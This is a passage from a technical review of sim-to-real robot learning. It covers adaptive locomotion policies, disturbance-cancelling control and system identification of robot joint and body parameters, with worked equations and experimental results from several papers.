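In step 3, the simulated robot moves according to the student's own estimates, for the same reason as in Yu and colleagues' method. Training the policy took about 24 hours and 1.2 billion simulated steps on a desktop computer with one graphics card. Training the student took another three hours.

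Kumar, Fu and colleagues first compared methods in simulation. The test conditions went slightly beyond the training ranges and changed about once a second on average.

| What the policy receives | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| True vector *z* | 76.2% |
| Student's estimate of *z* | 73.5% |
| Nothing (domain randomization) | 62.4% |
| Estimates of the 17 original numbers | 56.5% |

Estimating the parameters explicitly worked worse than not estimating them. Kumar, Fu and colleagues conclude that recovering every parameter is difficult and unnecessary, since the vector only has to lead to the right action.

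The real robot, a 12 kg Unitree A1, carried up to 12 kg with a high success rate, although the training loads only went up to 6 kg. Without the student, it rarely fell under loads above 8 kg but did not move forward. With its feet wrapped in plastic, it crossed an oily sheet in 90% of trials, and it walked down the stairs of a hiking trail in 70%. In one run, the researchers threw a 5 kg load onto its back as it walked. The body dipped, two components of the vector jumped, and the robot recovered its height and rhythm with higher torque at the knee. The vector stayed at its new level while the load was there. The indoor comparisons used only five trials per method, or two, to protect the robot, when a method failed badly.

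A teacher's vector can also contain information that the student cannot recover. Kumar, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots*, had this problem with Cassie, a two-legged robot. Their encoder compressed 147 numbers into eight, and the student's error stayed substantial even with a window of about two seconds. They added a third training stage that freezes the student and continues training the policy by reinforcement learning on the student's imperfect estimates, so that the policy learns to tolerate the errors.

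In simulated episodes of up to 20 seconds, Cassie's average walking time before a fall was 11.4 seconds with the original method, 14.0 with the extra stage and 14.2 with the true vector. Freezing the estimate after the first time step reduced the average to 7.1 seconds. Each average comes from only ten episodes. On hardware, the robot towed a wheeled load of about 40 kg and kept its balance on wet plastic.

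### A heavier load or weaker motors

Some parameters cannot be told apart from motion. If *u* is the command to a drone's motors, *k* their strength and *m* the drone's mass, its vertical acceleration is

$$\frac{k}{m}\,u-g$$

where *g* is gravitational acceleration. A drone that is 25% too heavy has *k*/*m* at 0.8 of its normal value, and so does one whose motors have lost 20% of their strength. Both need 25% more command to hover, and they respond identically to every other command. The policy doesn't need to know which case it is in until something other than the motors pushes the drone. A gust of wind accelerates the heavy drone less.

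An engineer who wants to know what is wrong with the drone does need the distinction. *Interpreting Control Latents for System Identification via Conditional Flow Matching* (Zhang, Zhang and Mueller, 2026) decodes the eight-number vector of an adaptive drone policy into 19 physical parameters. It produces many possible sets of parameters for each vector, because a single best guess might match none of them. For example, quadrupling a propeller's thrust coefficient (thrust divided by speed squared) and halving its top speed leaves its maximum thrust unchanged. Averaging the original and changed values gives 2.5 times the original coefficient and 0.75 times the original top speed, which makes the maximum thrust 41% too high.

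Their decoder starts with 19 random numbers and moves them in 50 small steps towards a plausible set of parameters. During training, the program picks a random start θ₀ and a true set θ₁, and takes a point θₛ at a fraction *s* of the way between them, plus a little noise. The network *v* learns the direction of travel by minimizing

$$\big\|v(\theta_s,s,\hat z)-(\theta_1-\theta_0)\big\|^2$$

where ẑ is the vector inferred from motion. Different random starts lead to different parameter sets.

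To check the results, Zhang, Zhang and Mueller built a conventional controller from the decoded parameters and compared its motor commands with the policy's on recorded flights. In a fast figure-of-eight flight, the two sets of commands had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.08 when the parameters came from a decoder that outputs a single guess. When they attached a 100 g payload in mid-hover, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.61, respectively.

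The decoded models can also be used to tune the controller that steers the drone along its path. In simulation with unusually slow motors, this tuning reduced the average position error by 23% and the heading error by 45%, compared with fixed settings. The heading improvement is clear, but position errors varied so much between flights that the position improvement could be due to chance. With normal motors, the fixed settings, which the researchers had tuned by hand, were slightly better.

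### What the estimator should learn to predict

*Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (Iannotta, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to train the estimator. The estimator can learn to match the true parameters, to help a second network predict the next state, or to improve the policy's own training objective. In the tests, a real robot arm had to push a box to within 3 cm of a target. Each policy ran 60 times on the arm, across three surfaces and four boxes, and the figures are averages over three training runs.

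| Training of the estimator | Real success, mass and friction vary | Real success, centre of mass varies too |
|---|---|---|
| No estimator (domain randomization) | 69% | 32% |
| Match the true parameters | 71% | 33% |
| Predict the next state | 78% | 48% |
| Improve the policy's objective | 78% | 31% |

Matching the true parameters helped little, probably because the friction force on a slowly pushed box depends only on the product of its mass and the table's friction coefficient. An estimator has to guess how to divide that product, which isn't necessary for predicting the next state. Adaptation also left much of the reality gap in place. Even the best method in the easier task fell from 99% success in simulation to 78% on the arm. The last method's 31% averages very uneven results, because one of its three training runs never produced a competent policy.

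If ordinary motion reveals too little about the robot's parameters, the robot can move specifically to identify them. In *Active Embodiment Identification with Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) train a policy rewarded only for accurate parameter estimates. Each part of the reward has the form exp(−*L*/τ), where *L* is the estimator's squared error and τ is a scaling constant, so it approaches 1 as the error approaches zero.

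In simulations of two four-legged and two humanoid robots, the estimator's error in total mass was about 0.25 kg, although some variants weighed up to 100 kg. Its error in the motors' rotor inertia was about 0.005 kg·m², for values between 0 and 0.015. If those values are spread evenly, always guessing the middle would give a smaller average error, 0.00375, so the estimator had probably learned almost nothing about rotor inertia.

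Maximum torque and speed were the hardest parameters to identify. The policy had learned to stand and make small to medium movements, which avoided falls but never pushed the motors to their limits. Bohlinger and Peters have not yet used the estimates to control the robot.

### Short and long memories

Explicit estimates can work well when the unknowns are few and have distinct effects. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) estimate trunk mass and the limits of each joint from the last 20 time steps. After an abrupt change in simulation, the estimates converged within 0.4 seconds, which is the time it takes for all motion from before the change to leave the window. A window of about 50 steps gave the most accurate estimates, but they chose 20 to balance accuracy and efficiency. On hardware, a Unitree Go2 kept walking with one leg fully locked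 and with a 5 kg load, while policies without adaptation failed.

An explicit estimate and a learned vector can also work together. *LOAD* (Ren, Zhu and Xiong, 2026) gives the policy both, so that a Go2 can cross narrow beams with an unknown load. In simulation, the combination performed almost as well as a policy given the true mass properties. The real robot crossed a 10 cm beam with 6 kg on one side of its body and a 15 cm beam with 11 kg spread evenly. The training loads went up to 8 kg. Above that, Ren and colleagues found weaknesses in both the estimates and the policy, so a perfect estimate would not have been enough.

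More drastic changes can take longer than half a second to identify. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) trains a single policy on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. The policy is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it turns the history of sensor readings directly into commands without a separate estimator. With six layers, it can use up to 896 past steps, or 18 seconds.

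The policy's memory persists when the robot falls and starts again. Training optimizes the policy for the total return over a series of attempts, so a clumsy first attempt can raise that total if it reveals how the robot's body works.

Liu and colleagues tested LocoFormer in simulation on ten robot models that were not in its training set. They scored it by how far each robot got towards a goal, with 1 as the maximum. LocoFormer scored 0.96 immediately and 0.98 after five seconds of practice, while policies trained for each robot scored 0.99. A policy that received a description of the body but had a short memory scored 0.78.

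The researchers locked one knee of a real Go2 while it was walking. The robot tipped forwards, then shifted its weight back and walked on three legs after two to three seconds. After they cut off its lower legs, it stepped in place for seven to eight seconds before it began to walk with large swings of its thighs. Neither condition was part of training. Training took about 500 times as much computation as training a policy for one robot.

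### Cancelling the disturbance instead

Classical adaptive control can leave the policy unchanged and correct the robot's response to it. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Policies with L1 Adaptive Control*, add such a correction to policies that have finished training. They write the real rate of change of the state as

$$\dot x=F_{\text{nom}}(x,u)+\sigma(t,x,u)$$

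where *F*ₙₒₘ is the nominal model and σ is a disturbance that includes wrong masses, weak motors and outside forces. The controller repeats three steps every few milliseconds:

1. Predict the state from the nominal model and the current disturbance estimate, and subtract the measured state to get the prediction error x̃.
2. Calculate a new estimate from that error, where *T* is the time between updates and *a* is a positive constant:

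$$\hat\sigma=-\frac{a}{e^{aT}-1}\,\tilde x$$

3. Smooth the part of the estimate that the motors can counteract, and subtract it from the policy's command.

*A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (2025) explains that the smoothing keeps rapid estimation noise out of the commands, where it could destabilize the robot. In Cheng and colleagues' simulations, the filter had a time constant of 5 milliseconds, a hundredth of the length of the window used in rapid motor adaptation.

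Cheng and colleagues prove that the estimation error stays below a calculable bound after the first update, and that this bound shrinks to zero as *T* does. The proof requires a known nominal model in which commands act linearly, limits on how fast the disturbance can change, and noise-free measurements. It also assumes that the state and commands stay within fixed limits, so it cannot guarantee that the robot won't fall.

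*Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) cautions that guarantees in adaptive control typically rely on the uncertainty being constant or changing slowly. Cheng and colleagues' bound allows faster changes but becomes looser as the rate of change increases.

For a constant disturbance, the formula's estimate settles at e^(−aT) times the true value, so its accuracy depends on the settings *a* and *T*. Cheng and colleagues used *a* = 10 and *T* = 5 milliseconds in one simulation, which gives 95% of the true value. In most of their hardware tests *a* was 150, which gives only 47%.

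Even so, the correction helped on hardware. The test machine had two hinged links and a motor only at the first joint, and the policy had to swing both links upright and balance them. Cheng and colleagues tried six conditions, including weaker motors, added weights and a rubber band, and report one success or failure per condition. The correction raised the number of successes from two to five for an ordinary policy, and from five to six for a policy trained with domain randomization.

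The correction can cancel only disturbances that the motors can oppose. A drone's propellers push along its own vertical axis, so they cannot directly cancel a sideways wind. In simulated wind, the correction helped but did not bring the drone back to its ideal path. For the same reason, no motor command can replace missing friction. A robot on oil needs a different gait, which rapid motor adaptation can provide but this correction cannot. The method also assumes continuous dynamics, but the forces on a walking robot jump each time a foot lands.

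### The first moments after a change

An estimator can detect new conditions only after the robot has moved under them. If a robot's body is 0.3 metres above its point of support, an uncorrected lean of 2 degrees grows to about 10 degrees in 0.4 seconds, the time that Li and colleagues' estimates take to converge. The policy can still react to the tilt during that time, but with an outdated estimate of the load or the floor, so it must be robust enough to keep the robot upright until the estimate converges.

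Robots fell in some of the experiments. Kumar, Fu and colleagues report failures after sudden drops on stairs and when rocks blocked several legs at once. Liu and colleagues ran LocoFormer on a two-legged robot without ankle motors, which fell on its first attempt and walked stably on its third. That learning is impressive, but it is of little use on a staircase, where the robot needs to stay up on its first attempt.

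Adaptation to structural mismatch is limited by what the simulator can represent. The lagging motor described earlier looks almost full-strength in slow movements and half-strength in fast ones. An estimator that updates continually could switch between these two strengths as the robot speeds up. Yu and colleagues expect changing estimates to help with physics that fixed parameters cannot match. But a weak motor in the simulator still responds at once, so neither strength setting reproduces the delay.

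When rapid adaptation is not enough, a robot can stop and learn from new data. In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), a walking policy failed every trial with a 15 kg load and every trial on an oily surface. The researchers collected about 30 minutes of real motion for each condition, used it to adjust a learned model of the dynamics, and trained the policy further in that model. The policy then succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on oil.

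## Estimating physical parameters from robot data

Recordings of the real robot can also improve the simulator before a policy trains in it. System identification estimates physical parameters from such recordings, so it is the most direct way to reduce identification error. It has three steps:

1. Send the robot a series of commands and record how it moves.
2. Send the same commands to the simulated robot.
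3. Adjust the simulator's parameters until the two motions match as closely as possible.

### One step or a whole trajectory

Write *xₜ* for the recorded state, *uₜ* for the command, θ for the parameters and *f* for the simulator's prediction of the next state. The simplest objective adds up the squared errors of one-step predictions:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\sum_t\big\|x_{t+1}-f(x_t,u_t;\theta)\big\|^2$$

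Each prediction starts from the recorded state, so errors cannot build up. The alternative is to start the simulator from the first recorded state only and let it continue from its own predictions:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\sum_t\big\|x_t-\hat x_t\big\|^2,\qquad \hat x_{t+1}=f(\hat x_t,u_t;\theta),\quad \hat x_0=x_0$$

A long replay makes small errors visible. Suppose the simulated friction is slightly wrong, which puts a swinging joint's acceleration off by 0.1 rad/s². After one 20-millisecond step, the predicted angle is off by 0.00002 radians, about a twentieth of the smallest change a 14-bit encoder can register. After a second, if nothing corrects the error, it has grown to 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees.

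Replaying a long recording in simulation accumulates numerical errors, and a simulated foot that lands slightly early can change the rest of the walk. Engineers therefore often cut the recording into segments and restart the simulator at the beginning of each. In *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025) vary the segment length at random so that no single length biases the fit. They also penalize parameters that stray far from the initial guess, which matters most when the recording contains little information about them.

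### Searching for the best fit

Trying every combination on a grid works for two or three parameters, but a typical four-legged robot needs 49, and testing ten values for each would take 10⁴⁹ simulations. Random sampling takes less computation. *SimVLA* (2026) tests candidates in 4,096 parallel simulators and accepts one only if the errors in joint angles, gripper position and gripper rotation all stay below set thresholds. Running the simulators in parallel cut calibration from hours to minutes.

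Evolutionary search makes better use of earlier results when choosing which parameter values to try next. The most common version, CMA-ES, draws a batch of candidate values from a normal distribution and replays the recording in simulation with each. It then shifts and reshapes the distribution to favour the candidates with the smallest errors, and draws again. CMA-ES needs only the size of each error, so it works with any simulator.

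Some random candidates describe bodies that cannot exist, such as one with negative mass. Sobanbabu and colleagues prevent this by rewriting the mass, centre of mass and rotational inertia as ten numbers that describe a possible body whatever their values.

A differentiable simulator also calculates how the error would change with each parameter, so the program can adjust each one in the direction that reduces the error. In *Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification*, Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2025) used this method on a motor from a small two-legged robot. They clamped the motor to a table, attached a rod of known mass and commanded random mixtures of slow and fast movements. The program fitted friction, damping and armature (the rotor's inertia as felt at the joint). On movements not used for fitting, the fitted model's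 mean squared error was about an eighth of the default model's.

They then trained a walking policy with each model and ran both on the real robot ten times, for seven seconds per run. Training with the fitted model increased the average distance walked from 1.12 to 1.64 metres and reduced unwanted turning from 109 to 27 degrees. However, the default model had no joint friction or damping, and neither policy was trained with randomization, so the comparison doesn't show whether a fitted model beats a well-randomized simulator.

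Gradient methods have two weaknesses. Kovalev and colleagues found that an unrealistic initial guess could make the simulator unstable. Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026) add in *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* that differentiable simulators rely on smoothed contact models, which limits their use for robots that constantly touch and leave the ground.

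### How much a recording can reveal

Suppose a joint's response *yₜ* to a command *uₜ* is θ*uₜ* plus random noise with variance σ². The least-squares estimate of θ is right on average, and its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sum_t u_t^2}$$

With *N* commands of similar size, the variance of the parameter estimate falls as 1/*N*. Doubling the size of the commands cuts the variance to a quarter, the same reduction as recording for four times as long.

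The Fisher information extends this to many parameters. Let *Jₜ* be the matrix of derivatives of the predicted next state with respect to the parameters. With normally distributed noise,

$$F=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_t J_t^{\top}J_t$$

By the Cramér–Rao bound, no unbiased estimate can have a covariance smaller than *F*⁻¹. In the example above, *F* is Σ*uₜ*²/σ² and least squares reaches the bound. For the foot that never slips, the derivative with respect to friction is zero at every step, so friction's entry in *F* stays at zero.

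The motions used to collect data can matter more than the sensors. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues, 2026) compared a motor model built from direct torque measurements on a test stand, taken mostly at steady speeds, with models fitted only to joint angles and velocities recorded during varied movements. On new movements, the test-stand model had an average position error of 14.20 milliradians, while the fitted models had errors as low as 7.54.

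Two parameters with similar effects are harder to estimate than either alone. Shin and colleagues illustrate this with a system in which a command pushes a joint forward and damping resists its velocity *vₜ*:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\theta u_t-\phi v_t+w_t$$

Here θ is the response to the command, φ the damping and *wₜ* the noise. If the joint always moves fastest when the command is largest, a weak motor with little damping produces nearly the same motion as a strong motor with heavy damping. Let ρ be the correlation between command and velocity, without subtracting their means. The variance of the estimated response is then

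$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\sigma^2}{(1-\rho^2)\sum_t u_t^2}$$

With a correlation of ρ = 0.95 between command and velocity, the variance is about ten times as large as with no correlation. To compensate, the engineers would need ten times as much data from the same motion, or a motion that sometimes combines a large command with a low velocity.

### Errors that more data cannot remove

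The Cramér–Rao bound covers only variance, but an estimate can also be biased.

Noise in the measured inputs is one cause. Suppose the friction torque in a joint is proportional to its true velocity *v*, with damping coefficient *c*. The engineers fit a line to torque against measured velocity, which is *v* plus independent noise *n*. With enough data, the slope becomes

$$\hat c=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(v+n,\;cv)}{\operatorname{Var}(v+n)}=c\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(v)}{\operatorname{Var}(v)+\operatorname{Var}(n)}$$

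If the true velocity has variance 4 and its measurement noise has variance 1, the estimated damping is 80% of the true value at any sample size. The velocity noise spreads the points sideways, which flattens the fitted line. Noise in the torque would not have this effect, because it is as likely to raise a point as to lower it.

These variances are realistic. Software often calculates velocity from the difference between two angle readings. If the readings are a millisecond apart and each has a random error of 0.0007 radians, the velocity error is about 1 rad/s. A joint whose true velocity varies by about 2 rad/s would then give the variances above. Moving twice as fast, or repeating the same motion four times and averaging the recordings, raises the estimate to 94% of the true value.

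One-step fitting is prone to this bias because every prediction starts from a noisy measured state. Replaying a whole trajectory avoids most of it because the inputs are the commands, which the engineers know exactly, and a single initial state.

Missing physics is the other main cause of bias. If the engineers leave damping out of the model of Shin and colleagues, the estimated response becomes, on average,

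$$\mathbb E[\hat\theta]=\theta-\phi\,\frac{\sum_t u_tv_t}{\sum_t u_t^2}$$

With a true response of 1, damping of 0.5 and a ratio of sums of 0.6, the estimate is 0.7. The motor seems 30% weaker than it is because its strength is the only parameter that can change to account for the damping. The lagging motor described earlier seemed half as strong in fast movements for the same reason.

A close fit does not rule out such errors. In a simulated test of the two-parameter system, Shin and colleagues compared fits to data from a steady push and from a motion that alternated between large and small commands. Both fits matched the data used to make them almost down to the noise. But the fit from the steady push had inaccurate parameters and predicted a new motion much worse than the other fit. Engineers should therefore test a fitted simulator on movements that differ from those used to fit it.

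### PACE

Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, present PACE, a method for estimating the joint parameters of legged robots from about 20 seconds of motion. They hang the robot so that its legs swing freely and command all the joints to follow a chirp, an oscillation whose frequency rises steadily. The legs move symmetrically so that their forces on the body cancel.

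Keeping the feet off the ground removes contact forces that the robot cannot measure. It also makes the joints' own properties easier to detect, because when the robot stands, each leg has to move the body, whose effective inertia is 10 to 100 times that of the leg and motor.

The chirp should ideally reach half the policy's command rate, because a policy cannot produce faster oscillations. That would be 25 Hz for a policy that issues 50 commands a second, but the robots' structures limited the full-body tests to between 2 and 10 Hz. Bjelonic and colleagues recommend reaching at least twice the highest frequency expected in the gait.

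PACE fits four parameters per joint: armature, damping that grows with speed, constant friction, and an offset in the measured angle. It also fits one command delay for the whole robot, so a robot with 12 joints has 4 × 12 + 1 = 49 parameters. PACE replays the commands in 4,096 parallel simulators and uses CMA-ES to minimize the average squared error in the joint angles. The search takes 10 to 24 hours on one consumer graphics card.

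The list leaves out the gains of the joint controllers, which set how much torque a given angle or speed error produces. Doubling a joint's inertia, damping, friction and gains together would not change its motion as long as the motor stayed within its torque limit. The engineers therefore cannot determine all of these values from joint angles alone and have to know the gains in advance.

The first test used a single motor with known weights attached. The fitted inertia was within 2% of the calculated value for the bare motor and within 15% with an added mass. When the motor's built-in software compensated for friction and uneven torque, it added 0.0081 kg·m² to the fitted inertia, about half the motor's real inertia. The robot must therefore use the same software settings during identification and deployment.

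On the complete robot, the fitted parameters lost some of their physical meaning. For one hip joint of Tytan, a 52 kg four-legged robot, the fitted armature was 0.106 kg·m², about four times the 0.025 expected from the motor and its software. Bjelonic and colleagues took a leg apart, let the thigh swing as a pendulum, and measured its inertia as about 0.079 kg·m², compared with 0.023 in the design drawings. The fit had added the thigh inertia missing from the model to the armature, because that was the only adjustable inertia at that joint.

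The two errors cancel when a leg swings from a fixed body. They may not cancel when the body rotates, because armature adds inertia only to the joint's motion, whereas a heavier thigh also adds inertia to the body's rotation. Still, the fitted Tytan model stayed accurate when the researchers more than doubled the joint gains.

The most informative transfer test used ANYmal, a 53 kg four-legged robot. Bjelonic and colleagues trained three policies with the same rewards, each in a different simulator. The first simulator had no motor model, the second used the manufacturer's neural motor model, and the third was fitted with PACE. Commanded to walk forward at 1 m/s, the robot fell into its safety harness under the first policy and averaged about 0.85 m/s under each of the others. PACE's main advantage over the neural model is that it needs only joint angles, while the original version of the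 neural model used about four minutes of data with torque measurements.

The researchers also used PACE on Tytan, on the 4 kg robot Minimal, and on ten other machines, including a humanoid and two robot hands. Minimal climbed 20 standard stairs in 46 seconds. The researchers trained all these policies without randomizing joint dynamics. However, they did apply random pushes and vary ground friction, which can't be identified from recordings made in the air, so the results don't show that identification can replace randomization altogether.

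PACE also cannot correct for physics that its model omits. ANYmal ran at about 4 m/s in simulation but only 3 m/s in reality, because the battery could not supply more current. Bjelonic and colleagues also list temperature and wear as limitations, since both change the parameters after the recording.

### Identifying arms and hands joint by joint

For a robot arm with a hand, engineers can often identify each joint separately. Adalibieke, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AdaDexTrack*, did this for a six-joint arm and a 16-joint hand. They sent each joint commands of the form

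$$A(t)=a\sin(2\pi ft)$$

and varied the amplitude *a* and the frequency *f*, keeping the motion within the joint's limits. They then replayed the commands in simulation and used CMA-ES to fit the joint's stiffness and damping. This replaces one search over 44 parameters with 22 searches over two, but it can miss forces that one moving joint exerts on another.

*Vid2Sid* (2026) explains why such commands are useful: the size of the swing, its delay and the time it takes to settle all depend on the physical parameters. For a joint with inertia *I*, stiffness *P* and damping *D*, the size of the swing relative to the command is

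$$\frac{P}{\sqrt{(P-I\omega^2)^2+(D\omega)^2}},\qquad \omega=2\pi f$$

Suppose a joint has inertia *I* = 0.1 kg·m² and position gain *P* = 40 N·m/rad. At 3.2 Hz, it swings twice as far as commanded if its damping *D* is 1 N·m·s/rad, and as far as commanded if *D* is 2. At 0.1 Hz, the same change in damping alters the swing by less than 0.1%. Damping would therefore be hard to estimate from a recording of slow movements alone.

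After the fit, Adalibieke and colleagues still randomized the robot's masses, friction, stiffness and damping by 10%, and the mass and friction of the objects it handled by 30%. The robot's range was narrower because the measurements had already constrained its parameters. They did not test a policy trained without the identification step, so their results on the real robot don't show how much that step helped.

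Other projects report how much fitting parameters improves the simulated motion. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the PACE procedure to fit friction, armature and delay for an industrial arm, which reduced the joint error from about 7 degrees to under 2. In *PyRUA-Dex* (2026), the joints of a simulated hand were off by 0.8 to 3.1 degrees under the manufacturer's model. One little-finger joint could bend 25 degrees on the real hand but only 15 in that model. After the researchers corrected such limits and fitted friction and armature at three speeds, the remaining error was about as small as the hand's own error in following commands.

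Some parameters affect a robot's motion too little to be estimated precisely. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) found that damping had a negligible effect on the motion of the LEAP Hand, the same type of hand that Adalibieke and colleagues used, so an inaccurate damping value does little harm, at least in movements like those recorded.

### Choosing informative motions

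A skilled engineer can design a good motion for estimating one joint's parameters, but doing so for a whole robot or an unfamiliar object is harder. In *ASID*, Memmel, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to choose the motion. They observed that exploring usually needs less precision than the task itself. For example, a robot has to know a ball's mass to hit it to a target, but it can measure the mass with almost any hit.

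ASID has four steps:

1. In simulation, train an exploration policy whose motion makes the lower bound on the estimation error as small as possible.
2. Run it once on the real robot.
3. Replay the recorded commands and fit the parameters.
4. Train the task policy in the fitted simulator and run it on the robot.

The objective in step 1 is

$$\pi_{\text{exp}}=\arg\min_\pi\;\mathbb E_{\theta}\Big[\operatorname{tr}\big(F(\theta,\pi)^{-1}\big)\Big]$$

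The trace (tr) sums the smallest variances that the Cramér–Rao bound allows for the individual parameters. The best motion depends on the true parameters, which are still unknown, so the program averages over random values of them.

In one test, a robot arm had to balance a rod with an unknown weight distribution on a narrow ledge. In simulation, the rod tilted by less than 1 degree on average with ASID and by 4 to 15 degrees when the arm explored at random. On the real arm, ASID succeeded in 6 of 9 trials, and a policy trained with domain randomization failed in all 9. ASID did worst when the centre of mass was near the middle of the rod, succeeding in 1 of 3 trials.

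In a second real test, the arm had to slide a puck into a target zone on a waxed board. ASID succeeded in 7 of 10 shots and domain randomization in 3 of 10. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur almost one time in five. The domain randomization policy also had no measurements from the real board, so neither real test shows how ASID's motion compares with a simple hand-designed one.

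Training an exploration policy from scratch can produce erratic movements on a legged robot. Sobanbabu and colleagues therefore start with a policy that can already walk, and they optimize only the commands it receives, such as speed and gait. Their method, SPI-Active, first estimates the robot's physical parameters from ordinary movements, then uses that estimate to plan a more informative series of commands. They tested it on a humanoid and on a four-legged Unitree Go2 carrying a 4.7 kg load, about a third of the robot's weight. Policies trained with the fitted parameters outperformed other methods by 42 to 63% in tasks such as precise jumps.

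### Separating the effects of parameters

A motion can reduce the total variance simply by being more vigorous, even if two parameters remain hard to tell apart. Shin and colleagues address this with informationally decoupled trajectory design, or IDTD. For each parameter *i*, they calculate the information that remains after accounting for all the others, known as the Schur complement:

$$S_i=\frac{1}{\big(F^{-1}\big)_{ii}}$$

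The denominator is the Cramér–Rao lower bound on the variance of the estimate of parameter *i* when the other parameters are also unknown. If the others were known, the information about parameter *i* would be *Fᵢᵢ*. In the two-parameter example, *Sᵢ*/*Fᵢᵢ* is 1 − ρ², or about 0.1 when ρ is 0.95. Doubling the size of every movement quadruples both *Fᵢᵢ* and *Sᵢ*, so this ratio doesn't change.

IDTD scores each parameter by

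$$d_i=\frac{S_i}{F_{ii}^{\alpha_i}}$$

with α at least 0.7 in the experiments. With α = 0.7, quadrupling the information raises the score by only about 50%, so the program has more to gain from separating the parameters. It divides a ten-second motion into five segments and keeps each parameter's best score. One segment can then reveal friction and another the body's inertia. Finally, the program maximizes the sum of the logarithms of these scores, which heavily penalizes any parameter that no segment reveals.

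Shin and colleagues tested the designs on simulated robots with known parameters. The table gives the average parameter error as a percentage of the range searched.

| Motion | Go2, 50 parameters | G1 humanoid, 68 parameters | Crazyflie drone, 17 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed commands in each direction | 11.20 | 10.50 | 2.66 |
| SPI-Active | 10.28 | 3.72 | 2.79 |
| E-optimal | 13.54 | 5.15 | 1.59 |
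| IDTD | 7.31 | 1.28 | 2.11 |

The E-optimal design maximizes information about the least certain combination of parameters. It did best on the drone and worst on the Go2. The paper's main reported result is that IDTD reduced error by an average of 39.6% relative to SPI-Active across all three robots, but SPI-Active was not the strongest competitor on the drone.

The researchers then trained Go2 policies with the estimated parameters and tested them in the simulator with the true parameters. Without identification, the robot fell in 22.35% of trials. Identification with fixed commands reduced this to 2.59%, SPI-Active to 1.81% and IDTD to 0.71%. Most of the improvement came from identifying the parameters at all, and using better motions for identification removed most of the remaining falls.

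The gains were much smaller on a real humanoid, the Booster K1. Compared with the original simulator, prediction error on new movements fell by 14.4% with IDTD, 11.9% with fixed commands and 10.0% with SPI-Active. Shin and colleagues report that improvements in control were limited, and suggest that the robot's own sensors may reveal too few parameters. Structural mismatch probably also contributes. In the simulated tests, some parameter setting reproduced the target exactly, but such a setting is unlikely to exist for a real robot.

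### Learning how to search

CMA-ES starts a new search for every robot or object. *Dynamics as Prompts* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a neural network to do the searching. Its method, CAPTURE, uses in-context learning, in which a network adapts its output to examples in its input without changing its weights. CAPTURE updates the simulator between attempts at a task, unlike the online estimators in adaptive policies.

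After each attempt, the program runs the same action in simulation with the current parameter estimate. The network receives the parameters, the action, the simulated motion and the real motion from the last four attempts, and outputs new parameters. A policy that takes these parameters as input then chooses the next action.

The training examples imitate a binary search. In simulation, the target value is available, so the program can keep a lower and an upper limit for each parameter and narrow them after every guess. The next guess is a random point between the limits. If each guess halved the interval, an interval of width 2 would shrink to 0.125 after four guesses.

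In one experiment, a robot had to lift vegetables with a spatula without knowing their centre of mass. The network's only feedback was whether each vegetable tilted left, tilted right or stayed level. A single tilt shows which side the centre of mass is on but not how far away it is, so the network needs the earlier attempts to narrow the range of possible positions. The TuneNet method uses only the latest attempt to correct its estimate. The table shows real-world success rates over ten trials per object.

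| Object | Domain randomization, 9th iteration | TuneNet, 9th iteration | CAPTURE, 1st iteration | CAPTURE, 9th iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eggplant | 90% | 40% | 30% | 90% |
| Celery | 0% | 10% | 0% | 70% |
| Carrot | 0% | 40% | 30% | 90% |

The eggplant's weight was near its middle, so domain randomization succeeded in 90% of trials from the start, and CAPTURE eventually matched it but did not beat it. TuneNet also began at 90% on the eggplant, but it often moved away from a correct estimate after a success. The search clearly helped with the celery and carrot, which were less evenly balanced.

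CAPTURE's advantage was smaller in air hockey, where the program had to estimate five friction and damping values. By the ninth iteration, the simulated and real paths of the puck differed by 0.27 metres with CAPTURE and 0.34 metres with the best alternatives, but results varied by 0.10 metres or more between runs. Every iteration also requires another real attempt, which carries little risk with a vegetable but could damage a robot that might fall.

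## Training on a model estimated from limited data

System identification gives engineers an estimate of the robot's parameters and some idea of how wrong it could be. They can then design the controller in three ways. With certainty equivalence, they treat the estimated model as exactly true. With robust control, they design for the worst model in a confidence set, which contains the true parameters with a chosen probability. With domain randomization, they design for average performance over such a set.

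A system with a single state shows how the results differ:

$$x_{t+1}=1.2\,x_t+b\,u_t,\qquad u_t=-k\,x_t$$

Here *x* could be a robot's lean, which grows by 20% per step if nothing opposes it. The motor's strength is *b*, and the gain *k* sets how strongly the controller corrects the lean. Each step multiplies the lean by 1.2 − *bk*, so the robot is stable only if this factor lies between −1 and 1.

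An engineer who trusts an estimate of *b* = 1 chooses *k* = 1.2, which removes the lean in one step. If *b* is really 2, each step multiplies the lean by a factor of −1.2, so the controller overshoots by more each time and the robot falls. With *k* = 0.8, the factor runs from 0.4 at *b* = 1 to −0.4 at *b* = 2, and the robot is stable for every *b* in that range.

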